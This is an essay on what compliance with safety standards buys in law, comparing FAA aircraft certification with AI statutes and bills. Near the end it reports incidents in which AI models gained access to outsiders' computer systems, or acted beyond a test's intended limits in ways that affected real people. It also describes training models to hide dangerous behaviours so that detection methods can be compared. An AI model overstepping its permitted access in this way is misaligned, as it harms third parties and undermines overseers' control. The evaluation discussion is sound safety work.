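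The first company may also be able to keep its method secret, because the FAA publishes only a summary of a proprietary method and does not have to invite public comment. Secrecy could make it harder for competitors to copy proof they did not pay for, but it also reduces outside scrutiny. A union representing FAA engineers objected to "secret" certification requirements, and some FAA staff told GAO that companies modifying or repairing an aircraft would struggle to find out how its maker had met the rules.

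### Results so far

The new system started slowly. By July 2020 the FAA had not finished certifying any entirely new aircraft under it, although 11 were in progress. After accepting ASTM's first set of standards in 2018, the agency did not rule on any others until September 2020, by which time ASTM had released four updates. One applicant waited two years for full approval of its method.

Vague rules also created work. FAA staff in one office told GAO that an applicant had to produce ten times as much documentation as before, because nobody had matched each rule with the ASTM standards that satisfied it. Some staff and company representatives were also checking designs against the old prescriptive rules in case they had missed something. This is a sensible precaution, but it means an unusual design may still have to meet rules that were no longer supposed to apply to it.

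One company developing an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft said that the new rules had let it seek certification sooner, and that without them it would have gone to another country first. This is one company's account, but it suggests that how a rule is written can affect where firms take a new design.

The FAA has since fixed some of these problems, and in 2022 it published a table linking each rule to the relevant standards. In March 2025 it told GAO that approval times had fallen and that it had issued no special conditions or exemptions for aircraft under the new rules. The second result is weak evidence of a lighter burden, because replacing prescriptive rules removes most of the need for special conditions. Companies now negotiate over their methods of compliance instead, and the FAA's count excludes those negotiations. The shorter approval times are more encouraging, but they do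 not show whether unusual designs have gained as much as conventional ones.

Too few of these aircraft are in service to show whether they are safer. The FAA originally estimated that the rewrite would save $9.9 million in certification costs and bring $17.9 million in safety benefits, at a cost of $3.9 million. It said it could not usefully estimate the value of letting companies choose their own methods, especially for new technology. That freedom was the main argument for the rewrite, and its value is still unknown.

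### Light sport aircraft

The FAA has gone further with light sport aircraft, which do not need a type certificate. Instead, the manufacturer declares that each aircraft meets consensus standards accepted by the FAA. Under the original 2004 rules, a light sport aeroplane was limited to two seats, one piston engine and, if it operated from land, a weight of 1,320 pounds.

The weight limit on light sport aeroplanes was a crude way to keep them simple and slow. A manufacturer that wanted to add a stronger cabin or a parachute had to save the same weight elsewhere. In July 2025 the FAA removed the limit in a rule named *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification*, or MOSAIC. The rule instead requires these aeroplanes to be able to fly as slowly as 61 knots without stalling, which limits their usual speed when they land or crash. It also allows four seats and electric motors.

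MOSAIC relaxes the limits on the aircraft but gives consensus standards a larger role than they have under Part 23. A company whose design falls outside those standards has to persuade the standards committee to cover it or seek a type certificate, which costs far more than declaring compliance. The gap between standard and unusual designs could therefore grow, even as a wider range of aircraft qualifies.

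Relying on a committee also has risks. During the Part 23 rewrite, the NTSB warned the FAA about a case where it believed consensus standards had failed to protect against flutter, a vibration that can tear an aircraft apart. In 2009 it had urged the agency to ground a light sport design, the Zodiac CH-601XL, after several broke up in flight. MOSAIC's design rules began to apply only in July 2026, so their effect on accidents is unknown.

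### Making every firm argue its case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators show regulators how they had identified and controlled the major dangers on each installation.

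The argument divides a broad claim into claims that someone can check. A company might claim, for example, that the occupants of its aircraft will survive if the pilot loses control above 1,000 feet. It would then have to show that the parachute opens in time, that the landing is survivable and that a frightened pilot will pull the handle. Drop tests can support the first two claims but provide little evidence for the third. With the argument written out, a reviewer can see where the evidence is weak.

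A safety case addresses premise 2 by requiring companies to argue that even a conventional design is safe. This can change which design a firm chooses. In the two-design example, a firm paying for half the harm kept the standard design because proving the alternative safe would have cost $6 million, making the alternative $1 million more expensive overall. If the firm also had to spend $4 million proving the standard design safe, the alternative would be $3 million cheaper and the firm would switch.

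The drawback is that firms that would never have considered an alternative also have to spend the $4 million. The expense is worthwhile only if preparing the case reveals dangers the standard missed. A conventional design is also likely to remain cheaper to defend, because its maker can cite years of accident records and established practice.

A flawed safety case contributed to the loss of an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air pipe. The safety case, which BAE Systems had recently prepared for the fleet with a Ministry of Defence team, should have identified this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully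 for about 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases more generally. Many were long and obscure, and companies paid outside consultants to write them without enough help from the people who flew and maintained the equipment. The writers often tried to confirm that a system was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them short enough for people to use.

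The Nimrod case is relevant because the aircraft was old and familiar. A regulator may closely examine the safety argument for a rocket-propelled parachute but approve the argument for a decades-old aircraft with little scrutiny. Requiring every firm to prepare a safety case equalises the burden only if the regulator also examines familiar designs seriously.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that there was little evidence on how well safety cases worked. She thought it better to ask engineers to show how a system could be unsafe, because people trying to prove a conclusion tend to overlook evidence against it. A regulator could pay a separate team to do this, at extra cost.

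Safety cases also make the outcome less predictable. A company can check whether it has fitted a required part, but it cannot be sure that a reviewer will find its argument convincing. A safety case may also help a plaintiff, because it records the dangers the company knew about and decided to accept. A company worried about this might write a vague safety case, which would defeat much of the purpose of having one.

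### Limiting the safe harbour

Legislators can also leave a standard as it is and change how much protection compliance brings in court, as several AI bills would. Each limit on that protection makes it less certain, and so less valuable to careful and careless firms alike.

One option is to replace immunity with a rebuttable presumption. This narrows the gap in premise 1, because a plaintiff with good evidence of a safer design can still win. It also weakens premise 3, since a firm cannot safely ignore that design. But even a modest presumption can affect which design a firm chooses. If the firm in the two-design example normally pays 50% of the harm, and the presumption cuts this to 40% for only the standard design, both designs cost it $20 million and it gains nothing by switching, even if proof is free. A presumption also leaves the firm to argue its case at trial, so it might not have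 kept a company like DuPont supplying implant makers.

An expiry date addresses premise 3 by giving firms a reason to look for something better before their protection ends. The simplest version would protect a product only if it met the current edition of the standard when the firm sold it. The FAA already accepts ASTM standards by edition. It accepted the 2024 edition of the main specification in May 2025 and the 2025 edition in November 2026.

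Firms lose fairly little certainty under this version, because they know their legal position at the time of sale. Ending protection for products already in use would put more pressure on firms to improve them, but a company cannot easily redesign an aircraft it sold 20 years ago. Both versions depend on someone updating the standard promptly. If legal protection had followed the FAA's accepted editions between 2018 and 2020, it would have steered firms towards ASTM's 2017 standards while decisions on four newer versions were still pending.

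A duty to act on known risks would remove protection from a firm that learned of a danger and did too little about it. This addresses premise 3, because complying with the standard would no longer excuse a firm that kept a design it knew was failing. It also bears on premise 4, because experience in service can reveal dangers that nobody found during approval. The National Academies' *Recommended Safety Management Process* advised the FAA to give more priority to aircraft already in service, because most aircraft flying over the next decade would be either existing ones or new ones built to approved designs. In 1997 the agency's certification service spent 53% of its budget on certification and 35% on keeping existing aircraft safe.

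It is hard to define what counts as knowledge and as enough action. Lycoming had dozens of reports of loose carburettor screws and told mechanics to tighten them, but a jury might think it should have changed the design. A vague duty could also encourage firms to avoid investigating, or to destroy records as some aircraft companies did. The law could reduce the uncertainty by requiring firms to report specified failures by a deadline and letting them keep their protection if they carry out the fix the regulator approves.

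Legislators can also deny protection to a firm that concealed relevant information. This mainly supports the defence to premise 4, that standards screen out unsafe designs, because a regulator cannot screen out a danger it does not know about. For example, the General Aviation Revitalization Act's 18-year limit does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly misled the FAA, or withheld information it had to provide, if the information was relevant to the accident.

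An exception for companies that withhold information from the regulator should leave an honest company with nearly as much certainty, but lawyers can still dispute what the regulator would have wanted to know. Michigan's former immunity for drug makers had such an exception for information withheld from the FDA. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a jury could apply it or whether the FDA had to find the deception itself, and the Supreme Court split evenly on the question in 2008. A law could avoid much of this dispute by listing the information that firms must disclose.

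The remaining option is to give an alternative design the same protection as the standard one if an independent body has verified its safety. This removes the inequality in premise 1 most directly. Part 23 already does something similar for permission to sell, because a company's own method counts as much as ASTM's once the FAA has accepted it. Verification is also relevant to premise 4, since it should screen out the worst alternatives. Whether it does depends on the verifier's skill and independence. If firms choose and pay their own verifiers, they may look for lenient ones.

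Even with equal protection, the burden in premise 2 remains, because somebody still has to pay for the verification. A firm that follows the standard knows from the start that it will be protected, while a firm with an alternative finds out only after paying for tests it might fail. The verifier could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on what evidence would be enough, much as the FAA and a manufacturer settle the certification basis early in a project.

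## What compliance buys under AI laws and proposals

An AI developer that meets a safety requirement may gain permission to sell its model, evidence it can use at trial, or protection from lawsuits. Laws differ widely in which of these they provide and in how they treat a developer with an unusual safety method.

Suppose a developer needs to check whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies usually question the model and have experts try to draw dangerous answers out of it. This developer has found a way to look for dangerous knowledge in the model's internal workings. It believes the new method catches dangers that questioning misses, and it wants to drop the usual tests, much as Cirrus wanted to drop the spin test.

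### The American default

No American statute gives AI developers general protection from injury claims for following a safety standard. The policy analyst Dean Ball writes in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that injury law applies to software by default, since no statute exempts it. Software companies have still been hard to sue, partly because most injury law concerns physical harm and partly because customers accept contracts that disclaim liability. Ball doubts that this will last for AI, since a bystander hurt by an AI system has signed no contract with its developer.

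Hurwitz and Lu expect that, if such cases reach trial, courts will treat early AI standards as evidence, as they usually do with standards for older technologies. Industries normally settle on standards after years of engineering experience and accidents. With AI, governments and companies are writing the standards first, so a court has less reason to assume that following one makes a product safe.

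Many of these standards describe how a company should manage risk, not what its model must be like. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Another is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out a management system that a company can have certified. Following either could help show that a developer was careful in general, but it may prove little about whether the developer addressed a particular danger. A company that makes chatbots for teenagers could have a well-documented process and never have considered what the chatbot should do when a user talks about suicide.

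The developer with the new inspection method could follow both standards, because neither dictates its tests, but it might still be at a disadvantage in court. Judges decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear, and Hurwitz and Lu expect many disputes over AI standards to be about this. An expert defending the new method has to explain why anyone should trust it, without being able to point to what other companies do, as an expert defending the usual tests can.

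A developer's own policies may help show that it took care, but if it ignored one and this increased the danger, a plaintiff can use the lapse as evidence of negligence.

Hurwitz and Lu leave open whether courts will treat popular frameworks as good enough, since jurors might otherwise have little guidance. Few rulings are available to test the prediction. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful death case about a teenager's relationship with a chatbot, a federal judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule. The prediction is therefore based mainly on cases about products such as scaffolds and forklifts.

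### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives compliance with standards a more formal role. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet whichever of the Act's requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

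This presumption makes it easier for a company to show regulators that its system is legal, but, as Hurwitz and Lu point out, it does not settle whether the company was negligent. National courts decide how much weight to give compliance in an injury claim.

Standards matter most for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. A company can ignore the standards and show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, it can do the assessment itself whether or not it followed a standard. Article 43 makes an exception for certain biometric systems. A company can assess these itself only if it has fully applied the relevant standards, and otherwise must pay an outside body to examine them. This rule writes premise 2 into law, because it places an extra burden on the company specifically for departing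 from the standard.

For now the difference is mostly theoretical. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and were still working on the standards that November, when the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and moved the start of the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The committees have more time, but a company that wants to prepare early has to guess what the final standards will require.

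#### General-purpose models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These rules have been in force since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Article 53 requires every provider to document its model and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

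Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. Under both articles, a provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that non-signatories compare their measures with the code's and explain the differences. It warned that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because it would know less about how they were complying. These demands are a real burden, but any regulator that took safety seriously would require a company to explain an unusual method.

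The code does leave room for new methods. Its signatories recognise that a provider may achieve equal or better safety by other means, and that others should consider adopting such innovations. The developer with the inspection method might therefore sign the code and argue that its method is at least as good as the usual tests. This resembles an equivalent level of safety finding, but the Commission's AI Office lacks the FAA's decades of experience with those findings and its settled procedure for making them.

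### The new Product Liability Directive

A separate European law, the new Product Liability Directive, governs who pays when a product injures someone. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and covers AI systems. Ball wrote in *Hyperdimensional* that Europe's new liability rules left AI out, but he seems to have meant a proposal on AI liability that the Commission abandoned in 2025.

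The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. If the person shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the person shows that one is likely and the technology is so complicated that proving it would be excessively difficult. The company can present evidence against either presumption.

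Following a safety rule helps a company's case less than breaking one harms it, as in American courts. A court must consider the relevant safety requirements, but it can still find that a product that met them all was defective. The company has a defence if the law required the feature that caused the defect. Following a harmonised standard would not normally provide this defence, because the company could have chosen another way to comply.

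Another defence could favour new safety methods. In most member states, a company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. If the new inspection method works and its inventor publishes it, a competitor that used only the usual tests may struggle to argue that nobody could have found the defect. A safe harbour for standard practice would protect that competitor. However, the effect depends on publication, and the inventor might prefer to keep the method secret.

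### Texas and Colorado

Two American states have offered companies a defence for following the NIST framework or something similar. Neither defence covers ordinary injury claims.

The Texas law, in force since January 2026, forbids companies from developing AI systems for certain purposes, such as deliberately encouraging people to hurt themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. It also has a defence if it finds the violation through testing, even if it follows no framework, and the test might not have to be a standard one.

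Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. A company had a defence if it proved that it had found and fixed the violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, an equally strict recognised framework or one that the attorney general had approved. Legislators specified that the defence applied only to cases brought by the attorney general and did not affect other legal claims. In 2025 they postponed the law until June 2026.

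Because these frameworks mostly describe a process, a developer could follow one and still use an unusual test. The Colorado defence would have been less help to a company that managed risk in its own way, because the company would have had to persuade the attorney general to approve its framework or argue that some recognised body had endorsed an equivalent.

### Bills that would limit injury claims

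Other legislators have tried to protect developers from lawsuits by people their products injure. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models under state supervision. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for injury and property damage. An unconventional developer could have qualified by persuading one of these bodies that its model was safe, but it would still have had to pay for certification. California has not adopted this protection.

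The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025 and Congress has not passed, is narrower. It would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. The developer would have to publish how it built and tested the product and how it intends the product to behave, and warn professionals of known weaknesses. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. Because the bill requires disclosure and does not prescribe a safety method, the developer with the new test would qualify on the same terms as everyone else.

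#### Illinois's SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) offered the broadest protection. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The AI model had to have caused or materially enabled the disaster, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

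A developer would be liable for such a disaster only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its risk assessments at release.

These conditions were easy to meet. The developer would write its own protocol. The bill listed subjects for it to cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but set no minimum standard for any of them. A new model needed neither document if the developer did not reasonably foresee that its capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements of the European code, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, whether or not the agency concluded that they were safe.

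Under SB 3444, an unconventional developer could have described the new inspection method in its protocol and received the same protection as its competitors. The bill therefore would not have favoured standard methods in the way critics of prescriptive standards fear. It had the other problem from the two-design example, that a firm which pays for little of the harm has little reason to choose the safer design. A careful developer and a merely negligent one would both have paid nothing for a disaster the bill covered.

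The bill might also have discouraged late improvements. A developer that found a better test shortly before release would have had to amend its published protocol or risk losing protection by departing from it. The developer could have avoided this by keeping the protocol vague.

Oddly, the size threshold would have made it harder to sue over larger attacks. If a careless developer enabled an attack that seriously injured 99 people and did less than $1 billion of damage, the victims could sue for negligence, but if the attack injured 100, they would have to show that the developer had been reckless. The bill did not assign the burden of proof on the other conditions. A developer would probably have had to prove that it had met them, since it was relying on the exemption, but most of the records that might show recklessness would be in its own files.

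Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. By May, OpenAI had changed its position. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reproduces a report that the company told the Illinois Senate it did not support the safe harbour. OpenAI said it had backed the bill for other reasons and had been silent on that provision. Cutinello, a reporter for The Daily Line, described the bill as an OpenAI initiative, which is a little hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation.

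The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, the last of several deadlines (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed.

### Laws that require a published safety plan

SB 315 resembles laws in California and New York. All three apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents.

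None of these laws protects against injury claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* is the clearest on this point, because its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. It also gives injured people no new right to sue over a violation, and the law firm Fisher Phillips reports that New York's law doesn't either. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

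California's legislators wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same words. A developer would struggle to persuade a judge that either legislature intended a published plan to take the place of ordinary care.

Compliance mainly lets a developer avoid fines. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest that has to publish a plan. It is a far smaller share for the largest developers, so the fines alone are unlikely to change an important safety decision.

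The laws may still affect injury claims indirectly. A plaintiff could use a published plan to show what the developer knew about a danger, and a departure from the plan as evidence of carelessness. Proving that the departure caused the injury would be harder. A developer that fails to publish a report on time breaks the law, but the missing report may have had nothing to do with the accident. Similarly, in *Brown v. Shyne*, a practitioner's lack of a licence did not prove careless treatment.

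Under California's law, a developer can put an unusual method in its plan. The plan must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but the law does not prescribe a test. If the developer changes its methods significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new plan and its reasons. The developer's main risk is promising more than it delivers, because the attorney general can penalise it for not following its own plan. A company that commits to an ambitious experimental test could therefore be worse off than one that commits to an easy test.

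Illinois also requires an annual audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a financially independent auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and report any material deviations and the developer's reasons for them. The audit would show whether the developer had carried out its inspection method as promised, but not necessarily whether the method worked.

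All three states may let a developer meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois, unlike the other two, will accept a federal system only if it includes independent audits. Complying this way replaces those state duties with federal ones and again gives no protection from lawsuits.

Federal legislation could change the liability rules in every state. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated July, would put frontier AI development under federal oversight. As *Riegel* and *Durnell* show, whether a federal law blocks injury claims can depend on a few words in its preemption clause. AI developers therefore have reason to care about that clause even if they support the rest of the law.

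### Arguments over a safe harbour for AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes one of the more careful cases for legally protecting developers who volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. A body would check that a developer met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, people could not sue the developer for harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

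The plan allows several bodies with different technical standards to compete. The developer with the new inspection method could look for one willing to assess it, or stay outside the system and accept ordinary liability. Ball thinks AI changes too quickly for a single government regulator to keep up. With competing bodies, developers also might not have to satisfy one particular committee to get protection. But a developer could look for the least demanding body. Ball includes safeguards against bodies lowering their standards to attract developers, and these would have to work well, because both the developer and the body it pays would benefit from an easy approval.

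Limiting the protection to misuse has some logic, since a developer cannot control everything its customers do. But the developer can make misuse harder, and liability gives it a reason to. Misuse would also be hard to distinguish from malfunction. If a user gives an AI agent a vague instruction and the agent breaks into a company's computers, a court would have to decide which of the two had occurred.

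Weil and Arnold (2025) oppose broad safe harbours in their comments for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a report to California's governor. They argue that nobody yet knows how large the risks are or which precautions work, so legislators cannot be confident that the conditions for protection are the right ones. A developer with a safe harbour would have much less reason to take precautions beyond those conditions. They add that it would be historically unusual to remove liability in return for measures as light as publishing information or having an outside party check it.

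They argue that liability also suits uncertainty better than detailed rules do, because it costs a developer little if the feared harm never happens, and courts can decide after an accident, when they know more. Insurance cannot replace liability, because a company that expects to pay nothing for an accident has no reason to insure against it.

The economic models mostly support this position. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, protection helps only if the body granting it can tell safe designs from unsafe ones well enough. Ball himself writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, so it is doubtful that a private certifier could reliably tell which designs are safe. Weil and Arnold accept that limiting liability may be justified where injuries are common even when everyone is careful, as in healthcare. Courts there are more likely to blame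 developers for accidents the developers could not have prevented.

In *Hyperdimensional*, Ball offers the reasonable reply that liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent disasters, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. If he is right, a safe harbour for catastrophes would reduce safety less than it seems to. But something else would then have to make developers careful, and the protocol that developers would write for themselves under SB 3444 was a poor substitute.

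In the same essay, Ball considers a simpler compromise, in which companies that followed industry best practices would have a safe harbour and others could still sell their products. A start-up confident that it had a better idea could go ahead without the safe harbour and rely on its insurance. This avoids banning new methods but gives them less legal protection than established ones, which is what critics of safety standards object to.

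### Bills that give compliance little or no weight

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, takes the opposite approach in its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause. Following a standard, or the whole industry's practice, would not help them. The conventional developer and the one with the new inspection method would be in the same position, so each would have reason to choose whichever test prevented more harm.

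Victims would have to prove causation and show that the harm met one of the bill's thresholds: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill would count harm from all of one developer's models over 12 months, so it could apply to a series of unrelated accidents. An early victim's family might not know for months whether it had a claim under the bill, though it could still sue under ordinary law.

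The weakness is that a catastrophe may cost more than the developer is worth. In Shavell's model, firms with too few assets spend too little on care, and AI developers could do the same. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance, but it makes every frontier developer that contributed to the model liable for the whole amount, which might bring in a second company's assets.

A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would also cover smaller harms. It would treat frontier models as products. Compliance with regulations, standards or industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim. Developers would have to keep records of their testing for at least six years, and a court could assume that any records they could not produce were unfavourable.

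This bill could still favour conventional methods. It lists practices that a court must consider when deciding whether a model is defective, including adversarial testing by sufficiently independent people and safeguards such as refusals and output filters. The list is not exhaustive, so the developer could present its inspection method as evidence. But a plaintiff could point out that the developer had skipped a test that the legislature thought important enough to name. Running every listed test would not guarantee a win either. A cautious developer would therefore probably use the new method and run the old tests as well. Similarly, Cirrus could add a parachute to its jet more easily than it could replace the spin test on the SR20.

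Running both sets of tests may make sense while nobody knows which works better, and it costs relatively little if the new method is cheap. It becomes wasteful if a future method is clearly better and the old tests take months.

Industry groups object to the whole approach. At an Illinois hearing that Cutinello covered, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association said product law was poorly suited to a technology that keeps changing and responds to what users type. She also argued that liability for AI output would violate the constitutional right to receive information. At an early stage of *Garcia*, the judge was not persuaded that a chatbot's output was always protected speech.

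Some proposals focus on permission instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. Under such a system, the developer with the new method would have to convince the government before training its model, and premise 2 would matter more to it than the rules on who pays for an accident.

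The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | What compliance buys | A developer with an unusual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American injury law | In force | Evidence of care | Can use it, but must explain it to a judge and jury |
| EU AI Act, harmonised standards | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Presumption of meeting the Act | Must show compliance another way, with an outside check for some biometric systems |
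| EU AI Act, code of practice | In use | An accepted way to show compliance | Must show that its alternative is adequate |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Some evidence, but generally no defence | May benefit if the method finds defects that others miss |
| Texas AI law | In force | A defence to state penalties if the company finds its own violation | Can qualify through its own testing |
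| Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed | Postponed in 2025 to June 2026 | A defence to state penalties if the company fixes its own violation | Needs a recognised or approved framework |
| California SB 813, early version | Not adopted in that form | Help in defending injury claims | Must persuade a private certifier |
| Federal RISE Act | Not passed | Protection when professionals use the product | Same terms as others |
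| Illinois SB 3444 | Returned to committee in May 2026 | No liability for catastrophes without intent or recklessness | Same terms, if its protocol describes the method |
| California SB 53 | In force | Avoids fines; no protection from injury claims | Free to use it, but must follow its published plan |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Start in January 2027; Illinois plans and audits in 2028 | Avoids fines; no protection from injury claims | Much the same as in California, with an audit in Illinois |
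| Ball's private certifiers | Proposal | Protection from claims over customers' misuse | Can choose a certifier or stay outside |
| Future of Life Institute, catastrophic harm | Model bill | Nothing | Same terms as others |
| Future of Life Institute, product liability | Model bill | Evidence, but no defence by itself | May have to justify skipping a listed test |

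## Whether the lessons of aviation carry over to advanced AI

Most of these laws let AI developers choose their own safety tests. Suppose a new law required a named set of tests before release, and the developer with the inspection method asked to use it instead. The regulator might copy the FAA and accept the method if it was at least as good as the required tests.

The FAA could make that judgement about Cirrus's parachute because it had accident records and a measure both sides accepted, Cirrus could repeat the tests, and the aircraft would stay much the same after approval. The FAA also had staff who could judge the evidence and refuse a certificate. An AI regulator would have only some of these advantages.

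### What could replace the altitude comparison

Cirrus had to show that its aircraft lost no more height when using the parachute than similar aircraft lost while recovering from a spin. Height loss was a good measure because people die when the aircraft hits the ground, and Cirrus could measure it in feet for both methods.

The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the share of dangerous models that each method detects. To measure it, the regulator would need models whose dangers it already knew. An independent laboratory could train some models to hide a dangerous behaviour, mix them with harmless ones and give the full set to each of two teams. One team would run the required tests and the other would use the inspection method.

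Suppose the required tests catch 60 of 100 dangerous models and the inspection catches 75. (These figures are invented.) Both methods catch 40 of the models, only the tests catch another 20, only the inspection catches another 35, and neither catches the remaining five.

The inspection does better overall, but a developer that switched to it would miss 20 models that the required tests would have caught. If those 20 could help someone make a biological weapon, and the 35 that only the inspection catches could only help with petty fraud, switching would make people less safe. The regulator would have to compare kinds of danger as well as totals, much as the FAA compared the parachute and the spin test in eleven situations. It would also need a large sample, because with 20 dangerous models and the same proportions, the inspection would catch seven that the tests missed and the tests would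 catch four that the inspection missed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The regulator might also ask for both methods. If one new model in 20 is dangerous and neither method gives false alarms, a model still has a 2.1% chance of being dangerous if it passes the required tests, 1.3% if it passes the inspection instead, and 0.3% if it passes both. Asking for both would be safer, but the developer could then only add its method to the required tests, never replace them.

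A bigger problem is that planted dangers may differ from real ones. Training a model to hide a behaviour might leave traces that the inspection detects but that a danger arising by accident might not leave. Cirrus didn't have this problem because it could test an aircraft in an actual spin.

The laboratory would also have to keep its models secret, or developers could tune their methods to catch those particular models. But developers would then not know beforehand whether their methods would qualify, which would make the safe harbour worth less to them.

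### Accident records and agreed measures

The FAA could use decades of accident records to estimate how useful the spin test was. As far as anyone knows, no AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind the new state laws address, so a regulator cannot calculate how many such catastrophes the usual tests have prevented.

Smaller incidents have happened, but they are much easier to overlook than a crashed aircraft, and counting them depends on developers searching their own files. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to outsiders' computer systems during such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. The company found a fourth incident in August, while collecting material for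 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Developers and evaluators also lack an agreed measure of AI risk. Cirrus and the FAA argued about how strict the parachute's requirements should be, but they could agree on how far the aircraft had fallen. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risk that AI systems will automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR could not settle the question even with a private version of the company's report and a lot of other unpublished data.

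### Tests that someone can repeat

In some ways AI is easier to test than an aircraft. Cirrus flew just over 60 spin entries for the European regulators, while a tester can run a model thousands of times. Copies of a model are also identical, so a defect can't be present in only some of them, as the loose nut was in Cirrus's rockets.

Repeating a test matters because a model can behave differently each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended limits that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the test five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

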